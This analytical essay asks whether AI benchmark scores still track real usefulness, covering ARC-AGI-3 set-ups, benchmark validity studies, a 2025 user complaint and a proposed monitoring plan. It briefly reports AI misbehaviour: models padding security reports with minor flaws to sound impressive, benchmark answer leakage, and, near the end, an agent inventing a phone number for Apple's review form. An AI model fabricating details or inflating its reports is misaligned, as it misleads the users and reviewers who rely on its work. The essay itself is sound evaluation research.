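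| Scores drop on fresh or altered tests | Retest the same products on new tasks of similar difficulty | Cars: by 2011, when researchers measured road loads themselves | No alarm |
| Rankings stop predicting results on users' own tasks | Compare the order of products on the metric with their order in use | Cameras and processors: by 2006, two or three years after the split | False alarm in several studies |
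| Each gain costs more in something unreported | Track money, energy, labour or lost quality per unit of gain | Processors: heat, throughout the 1990s. Cameras: noise, by 2004 | False alarm |
| The metric's own makers withdraw it | Record the date, the reason and what they gave up | Intel: one year after the split. Canon: five. The EU: more than fifteen | No alarm |

The false alarms have a common cause, the slow and costly reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve. During that period, comparisons of outcomes, rankings and costs look bad whether or not the technology eventually raises productivity. Two other signs gave no false alarm for computing, because faster computers were also faster on programs they had never run, and people kept quoting computing power.

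Withdrawal by the makers avoids this problem but comes late. The most informative signs are therefore a broken mechanism and a lasting drop on fresh tests. Neither can replace an outcome measure, because a metric can lose one link to usefulness and keep others.

### Outcomes that rise more slowly than scores

AI shows this warning sign in some fields but not in others. Programmers' code output has grown several times as much as their releases. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR accepted fewer than passed the tests, but it is uncertain whether that gap is growing. In mathematics, scores and the number of theorems proved rose together.

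*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists a wider set of 28 failures from education, healthcare, software and law. In one, a hospital model for predicting sepsis missed 67 percent of cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of patients, although it had done well in its developer's own tests. The list has the same weakness as the five historical cases, because Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered examples that show a gap between measured performance and usefulness. Several also involve older systems, and the sepsis model doesn't generate text or images. Most describe the gap at only one time, so they provide little evidence about whether it is widening.

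Their definition of utility is more helpful than the list. They define it as the change in what a person can achieve because of the AI,

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before.

A person's performance with AI can be compared with how they work without it today, which measures assistance, or their ability now can be compared with their ability before they had AI, which measures lasting change. A student who finishes more exercises with a chatbot but then does worse in an exam without it has gained on the first measure and lost on the second. Few AI benchmarks include either comparison.

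### The untested link between benchmarks and work

Engineers could write the link between smaller transistors and processor speed as a formula. AI benchmarks are supposed to draw on the same abilities as a user's work, but many benchmark makers have never checked whether they do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

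Only 16 percent of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a model was better or just lucky. A test can also mislead without any cheating. In their example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

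These figures don't measure the gap between benchmark scores and useful capability, because a benchmark may be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. The review also stops before most of the agent benchmarks that companies now quote. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The link between benchmark scores and useful capability could plausibly weaken over time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to train on. Training exercises increasingly resemble benchmarks, and some leading evaluation platforms are also training platforms. A model could therefore improve more at tidy, automatically graded tasks than at messier ones, much as carmakers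 improved cars more under test conditions than on the road. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because proof checkers can verify results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide some evidence that the link still held in 2025. They fitted

score = σ(α × (C − D))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

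They then used C, the combined index, to predict METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The R² was 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, had a negative R², which is worse than guessing the average. But a time horizon is also a test result, so the analysis doesn't show whether C predicts how useful a model is to its users.

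### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

In July 2026 a drop on a new test seemed to expose a large gap. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Two slightly older models had done even worse on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

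GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, less than two months after an observer could reasonably have concluded that models had mastered little beyond the format of the old test.

Part of the original drop came from the way the organisers ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the model can also use its maker's features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing the conversation.

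| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The November figures for the standard set-up come from posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't label the set-ups, so the 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapted score.

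GPT-6.2 Astra's score differs by about 30 points between the two set-ups, far more than the gap between the leading models. It leads by about 2 points in one set-up and trails by about 9 in the other. The choice of set-up also affects whether progress is visible. Between September and November, OpenAI's standard score rose by 7.6 points, while its adapted score had almost no room to rise.

The score from the standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the score from the adapted one is closer to what a customer gets from a product that includes those features. Neither score measures results for a user. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't treat a near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

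In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although the organisers had expected AI to need more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. A drop on a fresh test is therefore good evidence that scores have diverged from useful capability only if it persists with a reasonable set-up and the next generation of models. The leaked answers that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are stronger evidence, because a better set-up wouldn't make those scores trustworthy.

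### Rankings that depend on the scoring format

Employers want to know whether the model that ranks first on a benchmark will also do best on their own work. They can first check whether benchmarks that share a label, such as "reasoning", agree with one another. Cronbach and Meehl applied the same kind of check to their imaginary anxiety test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Among the rest, those with different capability labels often ranked models as similarly as those with the same label did. "Knowledge" and "reasoning" tests, for example, were nearly interchangeable.

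In a regression that included both factors, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by an AI) predicted similar rankings on two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the regression distinguished only AI grading from everything else, sharing a label no longer helped predict similar rankings.

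BBQ is a test of social bias. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a model by its score on one named ability, but less so for someone who wants a rough overall ranking. If most capability tests reflect one general ability, they should agree with each other, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove that common factor before comparing them. They also left out tasks with more than one turn, so we can't conclude much about agents from their results. Finally, they compared benchmarks with other benchmarks rather than with people's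 work.

There is less evidence from users' work. On Epoch AI's own tasks, two models that were close on its index finished 17 points apart, but Ho and colleagues found that scores predicted performance well across models several generations apart. Both results make sense if scores separate strong models from weak ones but are a poor guide to the order of the leaders, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's model predicts for products that pass a very high threshold. This warning sign is therefore present among the newest AI models and mostly absent across generations.

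### Rising costs and withdrawn benchmarks

The evidence on costs is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $18,800, while its best standard run scored much lower and cost about $26,100. A standard run with no extra reasoning scored 35.2 percent and cost nearly $50,000. In these runs the better results cost less, whereas faster processors produced more heat.

On the Remote Labor Index, if the agents had spent their whole budgets, each accepted project would have cost $1,200 in 2025 and about $950 in 2026, so accepted work grew proportionally more than the budget. The warning sign is clearer at the software company that doubled its pull requests, where the cost per request rose about tenfold and the share that people reviewed fell. A count of pull requests shows neither change.

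Benchmark withdrawals are common in AI, so they are weak evidence of a stall. OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks after finding flaws in them. But Kapoor and colleagues list five prominent evaluations, including ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon, for which the makers or others released successors within two years. Often the old test had simply become too easy.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. The share was 54.5 percent among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent among those less than two years old, so being new helped little. The reason a benchmark is withdrawn therefore matters more than the fact that it was withdrawn. Leaked answers or bad grading suggest that its scores have been misleading, while many near-perfect scores mainly show that the test needs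 replacing.

### An alarm from March 2025

In March 2025 Dean Valentine published "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit", which spread widely on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, Romero (2025) presented it as unusually persuasive because it came from an optimist. Valentine had started ZeroPath, which uses AI to find security flaws in software, and reported a large improvement after switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Public benchmark scores kept climbing after that, but two later Claude updates helped only a little and the other new models made no significant difference. Founders of other AI start-ups had told Valentine much the same.

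Valentine considered several explanations. Companies might be training on the benchmark answers, or benchmarks might resemble exams more than jobs. Models might also be capable of the work but too inclined to give answers that sound impressive. When asked to report only serious flaws in live products, they kept listing minor or hypothetical ones, perhaps because they had learned to sound smart in conversation.

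The alarm rested on a flat outcome measure and on rankings that no longer predicted results, and both signs would have given a false alarm about computers. There were also reasons for caution at the time. The company's internal benchmark had started to saturate before the gains faded, engineers had built its software around older models, and security work is a narrow field. A commenter who ran evaluations at OpenAI thought "narrow" was fairer than "bullshit", since the gains in mathematics and tightly specified coding were real.

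Seven months later, ZeroPath (2025) announced that its scanner had found 170 valid bugs in curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. This was a vendor's account, and Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, later acknowledged that other AI scanners had contributed to the fixes. The result also doesn't show that the models had improved, because Valentine had said in March that ordinary engineering was improving the scanner, and that could explain the later success as well.

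The people who received the bug reports are a better source. curl's maintainers had complained for years about worthless AI-written reports and had closed their bug bounty. In *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's lead developer describes the current flow of security reports as "high quality chaos" and dates the change to about March 2026. In January, the programmer Willison (2026) had called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from the previous November, an inflection point for coding. When a commenter asked under the original post whether things had changed since Opus 4.5, someone, apparently Valentine, replied that they were completely different.

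A simple count of bugs found would give the wrong impression of the newest models. Each good search leaves fewer bugs for the next, so this outcome measure can fall as the tools improve. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Walker took the low count as evidence that the software around a model matters more than the model, but Mythos examined curl after earlier tools had led to nearly 170 fixes.

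Valentine's account was probably accurate for one kind of work between mid-2024 and March 2025, but it was a poor guide to the following year. Models still fail at some tasks. In July 2026 ZeroPath introduced CatastropheBench, which Valentine helped present. It gives agents the current source code of important internet software and asks them to find and exploit an unknown flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The models scored zero, and that score can't show whether they are getting closer to succeeding.

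### A monitoring plan

The 2025 alarm went out of date within about a year, so yearly checks are too slow for AI. Six-monthly checks would be more useful, with a combined index like that of Ho and colleagues as the headline metric, because single benchmarks fill up too quickly. The index and the outcome have different units, so the quantity to follow is

k = rise in the outcome ÷ rise in the index,

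measured over the same months. A fall in k means that users are getting less from each point of the index. If k is close to zero while the index keeps rising, usefulness has stalled.

| User | Data | Comparison | Result that would count as a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | Every six months, maintainers review patches from the leading model and from people, without knowing which is which | Acceptance, adjusted for how often they accept human patches, against the index | k is less than half its previous value in two rounds running |
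| Buyers of freelance work | Every six months, people judge AI work on the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, with the same tools and budget | Share accepted, against the index | The share rises by less than 6 points in a year while the index keeps its pace |
| Mathematicians | Each year, experts choose a new batch of open problems in the same way and record every attempt | Share solved, against the previous batch | The share doesn't rise for two years while the index does |
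| Accounting firms | Hours spent on each month-end close, by how long the firm has used AI | Experienced users against recent adopters | After three years of wide use, hours are no lower than at firms that have just started |

Sample size matters more than the exact thresholds. If a leading model's true acceptance rate is around 50 percent and maintainers review n of its patches in each round, the standard error of the change between rounds is

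√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 300 patches, this is about 4 points. METR's figures imply that adjusted acceptance was rising by roughly 9 points every six months, so 300 patches are just enough to distinguish that pace from a complete stall. Detecting a slowdown to half the pace would take about 950, roughly three times as many AI patches as METR's whole study covered. These are minimums, because adjusting for human patches adds further error.

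The 6-point threshold for freelance work also allows for chance, which could move the result by roughly that much between two rounds with 240 projects and about 16 percent accepted. The accepted share rose by 13 points in the nine months to July 2026, so a rise of less than 6 points in a year would be a marked slowdown.

The test conditions need to stay fixed. When a better set-up is available, the organisers should run the old and new versions side by side for one round, as European regulators did with the old and new fuel tests. They should also add some new tasks each time to detect leaked answers. If the leading systems score above 90 percent on a test, the organisers should replace it before drawing conclusions. They should report every result with its cost and the hours people spent checking the work.

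A bad result in one row would show that the metric had stopped tracking useful capability only for the users in that row. A broader claim would require bad results in at least two rows, plus either a lasting drop on fresh tasks or an identified reason why the metric no longer tracks capability. Following the same early adopters for several years would help distinguish a delay from a stall.

The plan should also cover cases where benchmarks understate what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a few long, realistic tasks that experts observe closely. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, and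 a score based only on whether the code worked would not have shown this.

One such success shows that a task is possible, but not how often an agent would succeed or whether the rate is rising. The organisers should therefore use these trials to choose tasks for the regular rounds, and publish the full record, including the cost and every human intervention. If k holds steady or rises for two rounds in a row, that would count against a split for those users, even if the level gap remains large.
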